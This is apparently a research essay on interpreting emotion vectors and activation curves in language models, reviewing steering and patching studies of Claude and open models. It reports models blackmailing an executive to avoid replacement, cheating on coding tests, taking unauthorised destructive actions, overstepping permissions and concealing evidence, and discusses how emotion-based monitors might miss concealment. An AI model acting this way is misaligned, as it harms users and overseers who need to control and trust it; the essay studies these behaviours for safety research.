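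But eight prompts is a small sample, and the correlation may partly reflect some emotions scoring higher than others on every prompt. Suppose that for each of two prompts, "loving" scores 3 at the colon and "angry" scores 0. If the replies score 3.1 and 2.9 for "loving" and 0.1 and −0.1 for "angry", the correlation over all four points is above 0.99, even though the colon's scores are identical for the two prompts and so cannot predict how their replies differ. Correlating the scores separately for each emotion, over many more prompts, would remove this problem.

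Even a perfect correlation would show only that the score at the colon predicts the reply, not that it affects it. The model computes the first token of the reply from the activation at the colon, but the emotion component of that activation may not affect the token, and every later token can attend directly to the user's message. The message could therefore produce a high "loving" score at the colon and separately produce a caring reply. In that case, changing the emotion score at the colon would not change the reply.

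*Many Are My Names* (2026) reads SAE features at the five tokens between the user's turn and the model's turn in Google's Gemma, and cites the emotion result as one reason for doing so. The last of these tokens is a line break, so relying on that result assumes that a finding about a colon in Claude also holds for a different token in a different model.

### A line break that predicts the rhyme

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested both prediction and cause at the same token, the line break in a rhyming couplet. They gave models the first line, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and let them write the second. They trained linear probes on the activation at the line break to predict the rhyming word at the end of the second line, about eight tokens ahead. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, these probes did far better than probes at the tokens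 that followed. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

In Gemma-3-27B, replacing (patching) the layer 33 activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme switched the second line to that rhyme 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, but patching the last word of the first line did change the rhyme, so those two models took the rhyme from the word itself. Their line-break activations probably contained the rhyme only because the line break had attended to that word.

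The 63% comes from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. But the difference between the models is much larger than that uncertainty. Ma and Rui also found that five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break accounted for about 90% of Gemma's effect.

### How to tell a summary from a sink

These experiments suggest a two-step test. The first step is to change the meaning of the earlier text, keeping the punctuation and everything after it fixed, and see whether the score at the punctuation changes. The second is to patch the activation at the punctuation from one version into the other and see whether the output changes.

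| Does the score change? | Does the output change after patching? | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The score comes from the type of token, as at a pure sink |
| Yes | No | The token holds information that the model does not use from there |
| Yes | Yes | The token holds a summary that the model uses |
| No | Yes | The token holds information that the concept vector misses |

This example uses a simplified version of the party story and invented numbers. The first text is "John loves parties. He has a red hat. One day, he was invited to a grand gala. John feels very". The second has "hates" instead of "loves". If each verb is a single token, every later token has the same position in both texts.

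Suppose the first full stop has a sentiment score of 102 after "loves" and 98 after "hates". Most of each score comes from a spike that both texts share, so subtracting one score from the other removes it. A pure sink would score about 100 in both texts. The remaining difference of 4 may be information about John, so the full stop may be both a sink and a summary.

One pair isn't enough, though, because variation in the spike alone can move a score by about 2.2 from text to text in Llama-2-7B. If the full stop's spike varies that much, averaging the differences over 20 pairs reduces the noise to 2.2 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.7, and a mean difference of 4 would then be convincing.

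For the second step, suppose the logit difference between "excited" and "nervous" is 3 in the "loves" text, which makes "excited" about 20 times as likely as "nervous", and −3 in the "hates" text. The researcher copies the full stop's activation from the "hates" run into the "loves" run, and the difference falls to 1.8. "Excited" is now about six times as likely, so the full stop carried some information about John's preference.

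To check that this was sentiment, the researcher changes only the component along the sentiment vector v, from 102 to 98:

h′ = h − 4v / ‖v‖

If this lowers the logit difference to 2.1, it accounts for 0.9 of the 1.2 lost in the full patch. A change of the same size in a random direction should have almost no effect on it.

Matching the size matters because any large enough change can damage the output. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) applied this control to whole texts in two small Qwen models. Using the models' scores on eight emotion vectors, it classified tweets as positive or negative with 89% and 91% accuracy. But removing those emotion directions lowered the accuracy of the models' own classifications by only 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than removing random directions to a matched extent, so those classifications depended only slightly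 on the emotion information.

The patch also has to be made at a layer after the information has reached the punctuation and before later tokens have finished retrieving it, so the researcher should try every layer. Even if the effect is weak at every layer, the punctuation may still hold a summary, because later tokens can attend to the word "loves" instead. Patching the words before the full stop as well shows how much of the information later tokens get from those words.

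Hollowell found that emotion vectors in Gemma 2 27B peaked at punctuation, numerals and similar tokens 51.5% of the time. Random directions did so 66% of the time, so part of the pattern is unrelated to emotion. But many of the numerals belonged to placeholders such as "NAME_1", which replaced people's names in emotional passages, and the model may have stored information about the person there. These peaks have not yet gone through the second step, for which Hollowell proposes patching or removing the emotion directions only at these tokens. If the emotion scores in the surrounding passage and the model's predictions stay the same, the peaks are probably artefacts.

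## The "desperate" curve in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Hollowell's emotion vectors for Gemma copy a method that Sofroniew and colleagues developed on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their study includes two curves for the concept "desperate", one from a run in which the model blackmails an executive and one from a run in which it cheats on a programming task. Both curves spike around the misconduct, and steering with the same vector makes the misconduct more frequent. The steering tests were not designed to isolate the spike, so these findings don't establish that the spike caused the misconduct.

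### From 205,200 stories to 171 vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words and had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics for every word, or 1,200 stories per emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Starting there also leaves out any spike at the first token. They then subtracted the average across emotions:

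vₑ = μₑ − μ̄

Here μₑ is the mean activation for emotion e and μ̄ is the mean over all 171 emotions. Every story is about a character who feels something, so whatever the stories have in common cancels out. The "desperate" score therefore compares a token with the average emotional story rather than with neutral text, and a score of zero does not mean desperation is absent. The 171 vectors also sum to zero, so their dot products with any activation do too. When the "desperate" dot product rises, some of the others have to fall.

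The last step removes directions that have little to do with emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and computed the principal components of the activations, which are the directions along which they vary most. They took enough components to explain 50% of the variance and removed them from each vector:

vₑ′ = vₑ − Σₖ (vₑ · pₖ) pₖ

In the six-token example from the first section, suppose neutral text varies mostly along the first coordinate, so p = (1, 0). Removing p turns the concept vector (3, 4) into (0, 4).

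| Token | We | have | no | time | left | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection before | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Projection after | −3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The peak at the full stop disappears because it came entirely from the first coordinate. But the score at "have" rises from 0 to 3, so the step can also add bumps to a curve. In Claude, the step reduced some of the fluctuation from token to token, and the main findings also held with the original vectors.

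### Changing only a number

A vector built from stories about desperate people might respond only to words that such stories use. To rule this out, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote prompts in which only a number changes. In one, a user says they took X mg of Tylenol for back pain, with X ranging from a safe dose to a life-threatening one. They measured the scores at the colon after "Assistant". As the dose increased, the "afraid" score rose and the "calm" score fell.

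The words around the number are the same in every version, so counting emotional words would give the same result each time. The size of the number itself doesn't seem to explain the change either. In the earlier example with 1,000 and 8,000 mg, the scores at the digit did not clearly differ in early layers, before the model had combined the digit with its context.

The prompt still determines the scores, so they are text-driven in a broad sense. The test shows that they depend on the text's meaning, so a curve can rise on a passage with no emotional words.

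### The blackmail curve

In the blackmail scenario, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another AI system is about to replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and note that the released model rarely blackmails.

The "desperate" score first rises while the model reads emails expressing other people's desperation, such as one in which the executive begs an employee to keep quiet. The score then spikes in the model's own response, as the model reasons that "only 7 minutes remain" and decides on blackmail. It returns to normal when the model goes back to sending ordinary emails.

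Someone who rated each sentence of the transcript for desperation would probably draw much the same curve. A score cannot affect the word it falls on, so only a rise before the model commits to a decision could have contributed to that decision.

One transcript also doesn't show how the score behaves when the model decides against blackmail. Without steering, the snapshot blackmailed in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. If the score spikes just as high at the deadline in the other runs, it reflects the deadline and doesn't predict the choice. If it spikes higher in the blackmail runs, it would be a useful warning sign, although it could still be a by-product of whatever led to the decision.

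### The coding curve

The coding run starts with a request for a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. The model's first solution is correct but too slow. After further failures, it finds that all the tests share a mathematical property that allows a shortcut. The shortcut passes the tests but doesn't work for lists in general.

The "desperate" score is low during the first attempt, rises after each failure, spikes when the model considers cheating, and subsides once the tests pass. Mounting desperation could be leading the model to cheat, but repeated failure could also raise the score and separately make the model look for a shortcut. The fall at the end doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because we would expect a report that all tests have passed to lower the score in either case.

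A useful comparison would be a run in which the model fails just as often and then finds an honest solution. If the curve shows the same rise, spike and fall, it follows the model's progress on the task and is not specific to cheating. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues more broadly that the emotion vectors may track situations that people happen to describe in emotional terms, such as having few options left.

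### What steering changed

Steering changes only the activations, while the emails and the failing tests stay the same. The table combines findings from Sofroniew and colleagues with the rates of 72% for "desperate" and 0% for "calm" that Jeong (2026) cites in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*.

| Change to the activations | Blackmail | Impossible coding tasks |
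|---|---|---|
| None | 22% of runs | – |
| Add "desperate" | 72% | More cheating, in some cases with no visible emotion |
| Add "calm" | 0% | Less cheating |
| Subtract "calm" | Unusually extreme responses | More cheating, with emotional outbursts |
| Add "angry", moderate strength | More frequent | – |
| Add "angry", high strength | Model exposes the affair instead | – |
| Subtract "nervous" | More frequent | – |

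In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) attribute the 72% to raising "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together. Sofroniew and colleagues describe steering with one vector at a time, which agrees with Jeong's account.

The "desperate" vector raises both kinds of misconduct and the "calm" vector lowers them. This is good evidence that the vector's direction matters, because merely disrupting the model would not explain the opposite effects. But the two tests are not independent. When Sofroniew and colleagues computed each vector's direct effect on the next token, "desperate" was among the words that "calm" made less likely, so adding "calm" is partly the same intervention as subtracting "desperate".

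Strengthening an emotion doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour. At moderate strength, "angry" increased blackmail, but at high strength the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A monitor that assumed blackmail rises steadily with the "angry" score would be wrong about the highest scores, even though the behaviour there is no safer.

In the coding tests, the steered model sometimes cheated without using openly emotional wording. The "desperate" vector directly makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, so steering might work by putting desperate words into the text, which the model then reads and continues in the same vein. Subtracting "calm" did make the text emotional, with lines such as "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" But adding "desperate" increased cheating by just as much, and in some cases the reasoning read as composed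 and methodical. Steering may still have changed that reasoning in less obvious ways, for example by making the model give up on an honest solution sooner.

### Steered tokens and plotted tokens

The steering results show that the "desperate" direction can influence whether this model blackmails or cheats. They would show that the plotted spike influenced the behavior only if the researchers had steered the model on the spike's tokens alone. Sofroniew and colleagues report how often the model misbehaves with and without steering in the blackmail and coding tests, but they don't mention limiting the steering to those tokens.

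Effects on a probability p are easier to add up as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). In log-odds, the rise from 22% to 72% is from −1.27 to 0.94, a total of 2.21. Suppose a response has 300 tokens, five of which form the spike, and steering pushes all 300 equally.

- If every token contributes the same amount, the five spike tokens contribute 2.21 × 5/300 ≈ 0.04. Steering them alone would raise the blackmail rate from 22% to 22.6%.
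- If only the spike tokens matter, steering them alone would raise the rate to 72%.

Steering the whole response gives 72% in both cases, so it can't tell them apart. An intervention confined to the peak could.

In one test, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the same tokens they measured. They had the model choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They then measured emotion scores on the tokens that named each activity. The "blissful" score correlated with the ratings at r = 0.71 and the "hostile" score at r = −0.74.

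For the causal test, they steered only on the tokens of half the activities and left the other half unchanged. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo ratings by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these shifts would change an activity's win rate against an equally rated one from 50% to about 77% and 15%, respectively. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between score and rating predicted the effect of steering at r = 0.85.

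This is closer to the evidence needed to read a curve causally, but the push was large. The steering strength was 0.5, meaning the added vector was half as long as an average activation. Hong (2026), who repeated the experiments on an open model in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, notes that the cosine similarities in Claude's number tests stayed between about −0.08 and 0.08. At a cosine of 0.08, the emotion component is 8% of the activation's length. The added vector was about six times that size, and Sofroniew and colleagues applied it at several layers, so its effects could accumulate. The preference test shows what the vectors can do at the measured tokens, but the natural variation in the scores may have a much smaller effect.

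### A local score

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors mostly encode the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming phrase, so a "desperate" score that stays high for 50 tokens doesn't necessarily show a lasting mood. If Claude writes a story, for example, the scores follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end.

The clearest example is a prompt about an anniversary party. A user who has been married for 10 years writes that things have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, and both versions continue with the same sentence about throwing a big party. In early layers, the "happy" score differs between the versions mainly at the word "hard" or "good" and is almost the same over the shared sentence. In late layers, the difference continues into the shared sentence, where it peaks at "throwing" and then stays small until the colon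 before the reply, where it is large again.

Late-layer scores therefore carry some context forward, in amounts that vary from word to word. A raised stretch of the curve may come from many phrases that each involve desperation, or from something much earlier in the text. The party example suggests that a researcher could tell which by keeping the words of the stretch fixed and changing what came before. In the coding run, the researcher could replace the early failure messages with neutral ones and rescore the later reasoning. If the score stayed just as high, the words of that reasoning would be enough to explain it.

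A low score is ambiguous for a similar reason. Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persists in the activations from one token to the next, but they note that the model can attend to emotion representations at earlier tokens. After the tests pass and the "desperate" score subsides, the model can still attend to activations from the failed attempts, so they may still influence the output while the score is low.

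Goldenberg and Gross think this is too little to count as a functional emotion. In people, fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions for as long as an episode lasts, and they see no such reorganisation in Claude. They call the vectors representations of emotional concepts. The dispute is mostly about what to call the vectors, since a representation of a concept can still change what a model does.

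### Replications on open models

Other researchers have reproduced the vectors much more successfully than the behavioural effects. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) built vectors for the same 171 emotions in two small open models, using only nine stories per emotion. In Claude, the main axis along which the vectors differ correlates at r = 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. In the small models, the correlation at the best layer was 0.76 for Apertus-8B and 0.83 for Gemma-4-E4B.

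The best layers differed between the two models, however. In Apertus, the correlation was close to zero in the first half of the model and exceeded 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma, it peaked at layer 16 of 42 and then declined. Sofroniew and colleagues took most of their measurements about two-thirds of the way through Claude. That depth would suit Apertus but not Gemma, so a researcher who copies it may plot a curve from a layer where the vectors are poorly organised. Van der Ben and colleagues did not test steering.

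Jeong used emotion vectors to steer nine models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. A separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in the generated text in 37 of 40 comparisons. The response was sometimes abrupt. When Jeong steered GPT-2 from aggressive towards calm, doubling the strength from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041. In the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, steering at every layer with a strength of 0.05 ruined the text, giving a perplexity of 1,870 compared with 15 at a strength of 0.005. These tests show that the vectors can change the tone of a text, but not that they can change a decision.

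Hong came closest to repeating the original at full scale, using 205,200 stories and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Hong tracked four emotions across six prompts in which only a number changed, including the Tylenol prompt. The scores moved in the expected direction in 19 of the 24 combinations of emotion and prompt. The preference correlations were also close to Claude's, at 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile".

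But steering had the opposite effect. The more positively an emotion's score correlated with preference, the more steering with it lowered the ratings (r = −0.96), and only 3 of 35 emotions changed them in the expected direction. Hong attributes this to positive emotions making Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly, which pulled the average down. That can't fully explain the result, because a smaller run on the same model had given the expected direction for all 10 emotions tested. The effects were also tiny. Steering with "content" lowered ratings by 4.6 points, while the averages for different categories of activity spanned 689. Still, Llama's scores predicted its preferences about as well as Claude's did, but that correlation didn't show how the ratings would change when Hong altered the activations.

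*Gemotions* (2026), an open-source project, tested blackmail itself in a compressed version of Google's Gemma-4-31B, with a steering strength of 0.05 and 100 runs per condition.

| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Add "calm" | 82% |
| None | 86% |
| Add "desperate" | 89% |
| Subtract "calm" | 91% |

The order is as expected, and the project presents the 9-point spread as a demonstration of causal influence. But with 100 runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the largest difference is about −0.4 to 18 points, so chance could explain it. The project also points out that a baseline of 86% limits how much the effect can show. This is true of increases, but an effect as strong as the one in Claude would still have raised the log-odds by 2.21 and the rate to about 98%, well above the 89% observed. The high baseline did not limit "calm", which could have lowered the rate by up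 to 86 points but lowered it by 4.

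## Smoothed emotion curves over long transcripts of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes emotion curves for two long attempts at hopeless tasks, one of which ran to more than 100,000 tokens. The researchers built the emotion vectors from stories, as they had for Sonnet 4.5. A token-by-token plot of that length would be too noisy to read, so they plotted rolling means over 500 or 2,000 tokens. Smoothing makes slow changes visible, but it can also make random noise look like a slow change.

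### Two hopeless tasks

The first task was to prove an algebraic inequality that has no proof. The model soon noticed that the problem was underspecified, but it tried anyway. The "desperate" score rose steadily and stayed high while the model claimed to give up and then kept going. The score fell when the model settled for a trivial case with the free variables set to zero. The model went over this approach 56 times, and the score spiked again when the model briefly doubted that the approach would work. Near the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores rose as the model confidently presented an incorrect final proof.

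The model wrote "ugh" and "I'm stuck" several times while it was failing, so someone reading only the text could probably have predicted the high stretch. The score may have fallen simply because the model stopped complaining and got on with the algebra.

The second task was a simple question that the model could answer only by running commands, but the tool returned no output. The model made 847 attempts. The "frustrated" score peaked early, as the first dozen commands failed. The "desperate" score rose gradually and then fluctuated as the model tried more unusual workarounds. The "sorry" score rose at the end, while the model drafted and redrafted its apology. In this transcript, the model also named the emotion in code comments such as "This is getting desperate".

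The transcript is more than 100,000 tokens long, so an attempt took at least 118 tokens on average, and a 2,000-token window covers at most about 17 attempts. The early peak in "frustrated" may therefore come from little more than one window of text. The start of a rolling mean can also be its noisiest part, because if the plot begins before 2,000 tokens are available, its first points average fewer tokens. An average over 100 tokens is √20 ≈ 4.5 times as noisy as one over 2,000.

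Anthropic presents both transcripts as examples and reports that high scores preceded undesirable behaviour, such as cheating, in "some cases". Two chosen transcripts can't show how often this happens, or how often the model behaves well after equally high scores. The broken-tool transcript may be a partial counterexample. The "desperate" score climbed over hundreds of failures, and the model finally apologised for being unable to answer, although some of its workarounds went well beyond normal use of the tool.

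In a separate test, Anthropic asked the model 450 questions about its own circumstances, scored the responses with the emotion vectors, and had a second model judge the emotion in the text. The scores' correlations with these judgments ranged from 0.18 for calm to 0.46 for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is), so the judged emotion accounted for between 3% and 21% of the variance in the scores.

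The rest is not necessarily hidden emotion. In one response, the model described "something that functions like resistance" but said it was "not distress exactly". The judge rated the expressed emotion only 1.2 out of 10, while the scores for depression-related concepts were two standard deviations above their mean. The judge could discount a feeling that the model mentioned only to deny, but a vector that responds to the topic of distress would still score high.

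### How smoothing turns noise into waves

Suppose the token scores are pure noise, with each score independent of the others and a variance of σ². The mean of w tokens has a variance of σ²/w. Two windows that start k tokens apart share w − k tokens, so their covariance is (w − k)σ²/w². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation between the two points on the smoothed curve:

correlation = 1 − k/w, for k up to w

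With w = 500, the correlation between points is 0.9 when they are 50 tokens apart and 0.5 when they are 250 apart. A high point therefore tends to have high neighbours for hundreds of tokens, so the noise looks like slow waves. Statisticians call this the Slutsky–Yule effect. Such a curve can seem to show desperation rising and falling when nothing in the text or the model has changed.

Some of the waves will also be high by chance. A 50,000-token text holds 100 separate 500-token windows. If their means are independent and normally distributed, we would expect the largest mean to be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The plotted curve also includes the overlapping windows in between, which raises its typical maximum to about 3.2 standard deviations. A researcher who can choose which of 171 emotions to plot will find even higher peaks.

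These are standard deviations of the smoothed curve, which are much smaller than those of the token scores. The height of a peak in the plot therefore depends on whether the researcher computes z-scores before or after smoothing. The table assumes independent noise, a 50,000-token text, 500-token windows, and z-scores based on the text's own mean and standard deviation.

| | z-score, then smooth | Smooth, then z-score |
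|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the smoothed noise | 0.045 | 1 |
| Expected largest of 100 separate windows | 0.11 | 2.5 |
| Peak from 500 consecutive tokens that average 0.5 standard deviations above the rest | 0.5 | About 8 |

If z-scoring comes first, a plotted value of 1 means that the tokens in the window average one standard deviation above the text's mean. This is 22 times the standard deviation of smoothed noise, so it is very unlikely to arise by chance. If z-scoring comes last, a value of 1 is common. Anthropic labels the curves "z-scored, 500-token rolling mean" and "z-scored, 2,000-token rolling mean", which could describe either order, so the height of the curves alone doesn't show how strong the effects are.

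The order of smoothing and z-scoring also affects how much a few emotional words can move the curve. Suppose 10 tokens in a 2,000-token window score 10 standard deviations above average, perhaps because the model has written "desperate" in its comments. They raise the window's mean by 10 × 10 / 2,000 = 0.05 standard deviations. This rise would be too small to see if z-scoring came first, but it would look like a peak if z-scoring came last, because it equals 2.2 standard deviations of the smoothed noise.

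Neighbouring tokens in real text share a topic, so their scores are not independent. This makes a smoothed curve vary more than these figures indicate, even if nothing important happens. The steady rise in the inequality transcript may well be larger than noise, but its smoothness is not evidence of that, because averaging over 500 tokens would make any curve look smooth.

Smoothing also blurs the timing. If the "desperate" score fell suddenly when the model settled for the trivial case, a 500-token window would turn the fall into a slope 500 tokens long. The slope would start at the event if the window covers only earlier tokens, and 250 tokens before it if the window is centred. The plot therefore can't show whether the score fell before or after the model wrote its decision, and a causal reading depends on that order.

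A before-and-after comparison avoids most of these problems. The researcher locates the decision in the text without looking at the scores, then compares the average score before and after it. With 5,000 independent tokens on each side and a standard deviation of 1, the difference has a standard error of √(2/5,000) = 0.02. If neighbouring scores are so similar that 50 tokens carry only as much information as one independent token, the standard error is √(2/100) ≈ 0.14. A fall of 0.5 would be convincing in both cases. Repeating the comparison with random directions would show whether the fall is specific to "desperate".

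### Forty cases of answer thrashing

In answer thrashing, the model tries to write one word and writes another, notices the mistake, and then makes it again, often with growing frustration. Anthropic estimates that this happened in about 0.01% of training transcripts. It occurs mostly with particular numbers, but also with things like variable names in code. The cause may be memorised sequences that the model completes even when it is trying to write something else.

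The researchers averaged the emotion scores over 40 cases. "Stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" spiked when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the thrashing, and returned to normal when the model recovered. "Safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite.

Averaging over cases reduces noise without mixing in neighbouring tokens, so a sudden jump at the first error stays sudden. If the noise is independent between cases, averaging 40 of them reduces it by a factor of √40 ≈ 6.3. The average also doesn't depend on one striking transcript, so it is better evidence of a typical pattern than either of the long curves.

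But a plateau in the average can also come from short bursts that occur at different points in different cases. Suppose every thrashing phase lasts 100 tokens, and the score is zero except during one 10-token burst at a random point, when it is 3. The average over many cases would be a steady 0.3, even though no single case had a steady score. Plotting a few individual cases beside the average would show whether this is happening.

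The fall in the positive emotions adds little evidence, since some emotion scores have to fall when others rise. The text is again an obvious source of the rise, because the model comments on its errors and expresses anger or distress about them. A good control would average the scores over ordinary corrections, in which the model makes a mistake, says so and fixes it on the first try. If "outraged" spiked just as high there, the spike would reflect noticing an error rather than thrashing in particular.

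The timing also suggests that the emotion scores respond to the failure, since they spike when the wrong answer appears, too late to have caused it. A later accident supports this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports that early prototypes of a safeguard altered Mythos 5's capabilities while it was running. This caused repeated reasoning failures, followed by apparent distress similar to that in answer thrashing. Failure can evidently cause distress, but neither observation shows whether the distress then prolongs the failure.

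### Emotion scores before destructive actions

The best evidence about causes in the Mythos Preview card comes from comparisons between turns, which don't use a curve. Anthropic studied cases in which an earlier version of the model, working as a coding agent, took actions that were hard to undo and that the user had not authorised, such as deleting files. It cut real transcripts off just before the action and had the model continue them many times, with and without steering.

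| Vectors | Effect of steering towards them | Natural score before a destructive action, compared with a benign turn |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less deliberation, more destructive actions | Higher |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More deliberation, fewer destructive actions | Lower |
| Careful personality traits, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More deliberation, fewer destructive actions | Lower |

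The natural scores come from transcripts without steering, and the benign turns come from otherwise similar transcripts. Steering and natural scores point in the same direction for all three groups. This comparison is much stronger evidence than a curve that rises before an event in one transcript, because it includes cases in which the event did not happen. Anthropic suggests that positive emotion pushes the model to act at once, while negative emotion makes it stop and consider the risks.

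The comparison is confounded, however, because on the benign turns the model went on to think before acting, while on the others it went straight to a destructive command. The positive scores may predict that the model will act without thinking, whether or not the action is destructive. Comparing destructive commands with harmless ones that the model also issued without thinking would separate these two explanations.

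Agreement in direction is also weak evidence about the size of the effect. Suppose steering raises the "relaxed" score by 10 units and makes destructive actions 20 percentage points more frequent, while the score naturally differs by 0.5 units between the two kinds of turn. If the effect is proportional, the natural difference accounts for only 1 percentage point. These numbers are invented, but anyone who uses steering to explain natural behaviour has to make this calculation. The steering also acted on every token, so its effect can't be attributed specifically to the turn before the action.

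The results rule out a simple monitoring rule, because a calm curve may be reassuring in one kind of task and a warning sign in another. Adding "calm" reduced both blackmail and cheating in Sonnet 4.5, but adding the similar emotions "peaceful" and "relaxed" increased destructive actions in Mythos Preview.

### A feature that can promote or prevent the same action

A high score can even have different effects within one task. In one transcript, the model lacked the credentials it needed and searched for them in places it was not supposed to look. An SAE feature that Anthropic interprets as "unsafe and risky code" was active intermittently and peaked when the model proposed its riskiest step. The peak could easily suggest the feature was driving the search.

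Moderately strengthening the feature with positive steering made the model search less, because it more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Negative steering also reduced the search, but the model didn't refuse. It worked on the task by ordinary means without considering the risky approach. A researcher who tried only one direction would conclude that the feature either prevents or promotes the search, depending on which they tried.

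In some other tasks, moderate positive steering made the unwanted action more frequent, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents the risky action, which makes the model more likely to consider it, but also carries a negative connotation, which can trigger a refusal when it is strong enough.

As support, the researchers note that the 10 emotion vectors most similar to the feature are all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". But these top three each have a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, so just 0.13² ≈ 1.7% of the feature direction's squared length lies along any one of them. The steering results are better evidence for the dual role.

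A researcher therefore can't tell from the height of a natural peak which effect dominates. To find out, they would have to raise and lower the feature slightly at the peak. If both changes made the action less likely, as larger changes did here, the natural level would be close to the one at which the action is most likely.

### Emotion or situation?

Peiris, who suggests that emotion vectors may track situations, contrasts two hypotheses:

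- **Functional emotions:** the model has internal representations that work like emotions and cause its behaviour. Desperation narrows its options and leads it to take extreme measures.
- **Situational contexts:** the model represents its circumstances, such as how many options remain, how likely it is that someone is watching, and whether an action can be undone. It then does what typically follows in such circumstances. Emotion vectors pick up part of this because people describe these situations in emotional language.

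Under the second hypothesis, the inequality curve follows the state of the task. "Desperate" rises as options run out, falls when the model commits to an approach, even if that approach is a cheat, spikes when the approach is in doubt, and is replaced by "satisfied" when the model presents the result. Peiris thinks that the rise in "satisfied" on a wrong proof is hard to explain if the scores measure functional emotions, since the model had achieved nothing. But people also feel satisfied when they wrongly believe they have succeeded, so if the model took its proof to be correct, both hypotheses predict the rise.

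Peiris's point about destructive actions is stronger. Paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, yet steering with either made the model more careful. This makes sense if both vectors move the model towards a representation of a situation that requires care. Proponents of the functional-emotions view have to explain separately why desperation precedes cheating and why negative emotions prevent destructive actions. They can do so, since different emotions have different effects in people too, but Peiris objects that this flexibility makes the view hard to disprove.

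Steering experiments provide the best reply to Peiris, who holds that in the task-failure transcripts the situation causes both the "desperate" signal and the cheating, with no causal link between them. Adding the "desperate" vector to Sonnet 4.5 made blackmail more frequent, although the situation described in the emails was the same. In Mythos Preview, adding positive and negative emotion vectors moved the rate of destructive actions in opposite directions on the same transcripts. If the vectors only recorded the situation, adding them would not have these effects. These results make Peiris's explanation less likely, although the system card reports no steering on the task-failure transcripts.

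Her hypothesis is still compatible with the steering results. If the emotion vector overlaps with the representation of the situation, adding it also changes that representation. Suppose the "desperate" direction has a cosine of 0.6 with a direction for "few options left", and only the latter affects cheating. Adding 10 units of "desperate" would then have the same effect as adding 6 units of "few options left", because the part of "desperate" perpendicular to that direction would have no effect. If only "desperate" mattered, adding 10 units of "few options left" would instead have the same effect as adding 6 units of "desperate". The researcher could distinguish the hypotheses by removing each direction's overlap with the other and steering with what remains. She could build the situation vector from texts that describe many or few options in unemotional language.

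### The missing cross-check

Peiris proposes a test that needs no new transcripts. She points out that Anthropic used different tools on different kinds of misconduct. One of these tools, the activation verbaliser, is a model trained to describe an activation in words.

| Transcripts | Emotion vectors | SAE features | Activation verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
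| Steering with features for forbidden actions | – | Yes | – |
| Concealment | – | Yes | Yes |
| Task failure followed by cheating | Yes | – | – |

In one of the two concealment transcripts, the model got around a restriction on its permissions and arranged for the evidence to be removed. In the other, it accidentally saw the answer to its task, used it, and widened its stated margin of error so the result would not look suspicious. No worrying features were active when it made the search that exposed the answer. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active when the model widened the margin.

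Peiris proposes computing emotion scores for these transcripts. If the scores stayed flat while the concealment features were strongly active, a monitor based on emotions would miss this kind of misconduct. The permissions case is especially useful because the verbaliser's descriptions show growing excitement while the model devises its method, then become purely strategic when it hides what it did. If the situational hypothesis is right, the emotion scores should go flat when the hiding starts.

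She also proposes computing SAE features for the task-failure transcripts, to see whether features for cheating become active before, during or after the rise in "desperate". If they become active before or during the rise, she would treat desperation as a by-product of the situation. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an early thought of cheating could raise "desperate", which could then make the model more likely to cheat. The comparison would also have to use the unsmoothed token scores, since smoothing over 500 tokens would hide the order.

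Flat emotion scores during concealment would show that emotions don't explain concealment, but desperation could still contribute to cheating after repeated failure. The flat-curve test is therefore more informative about what an emotion-based monitor would miss than about which hypothesis is correct.

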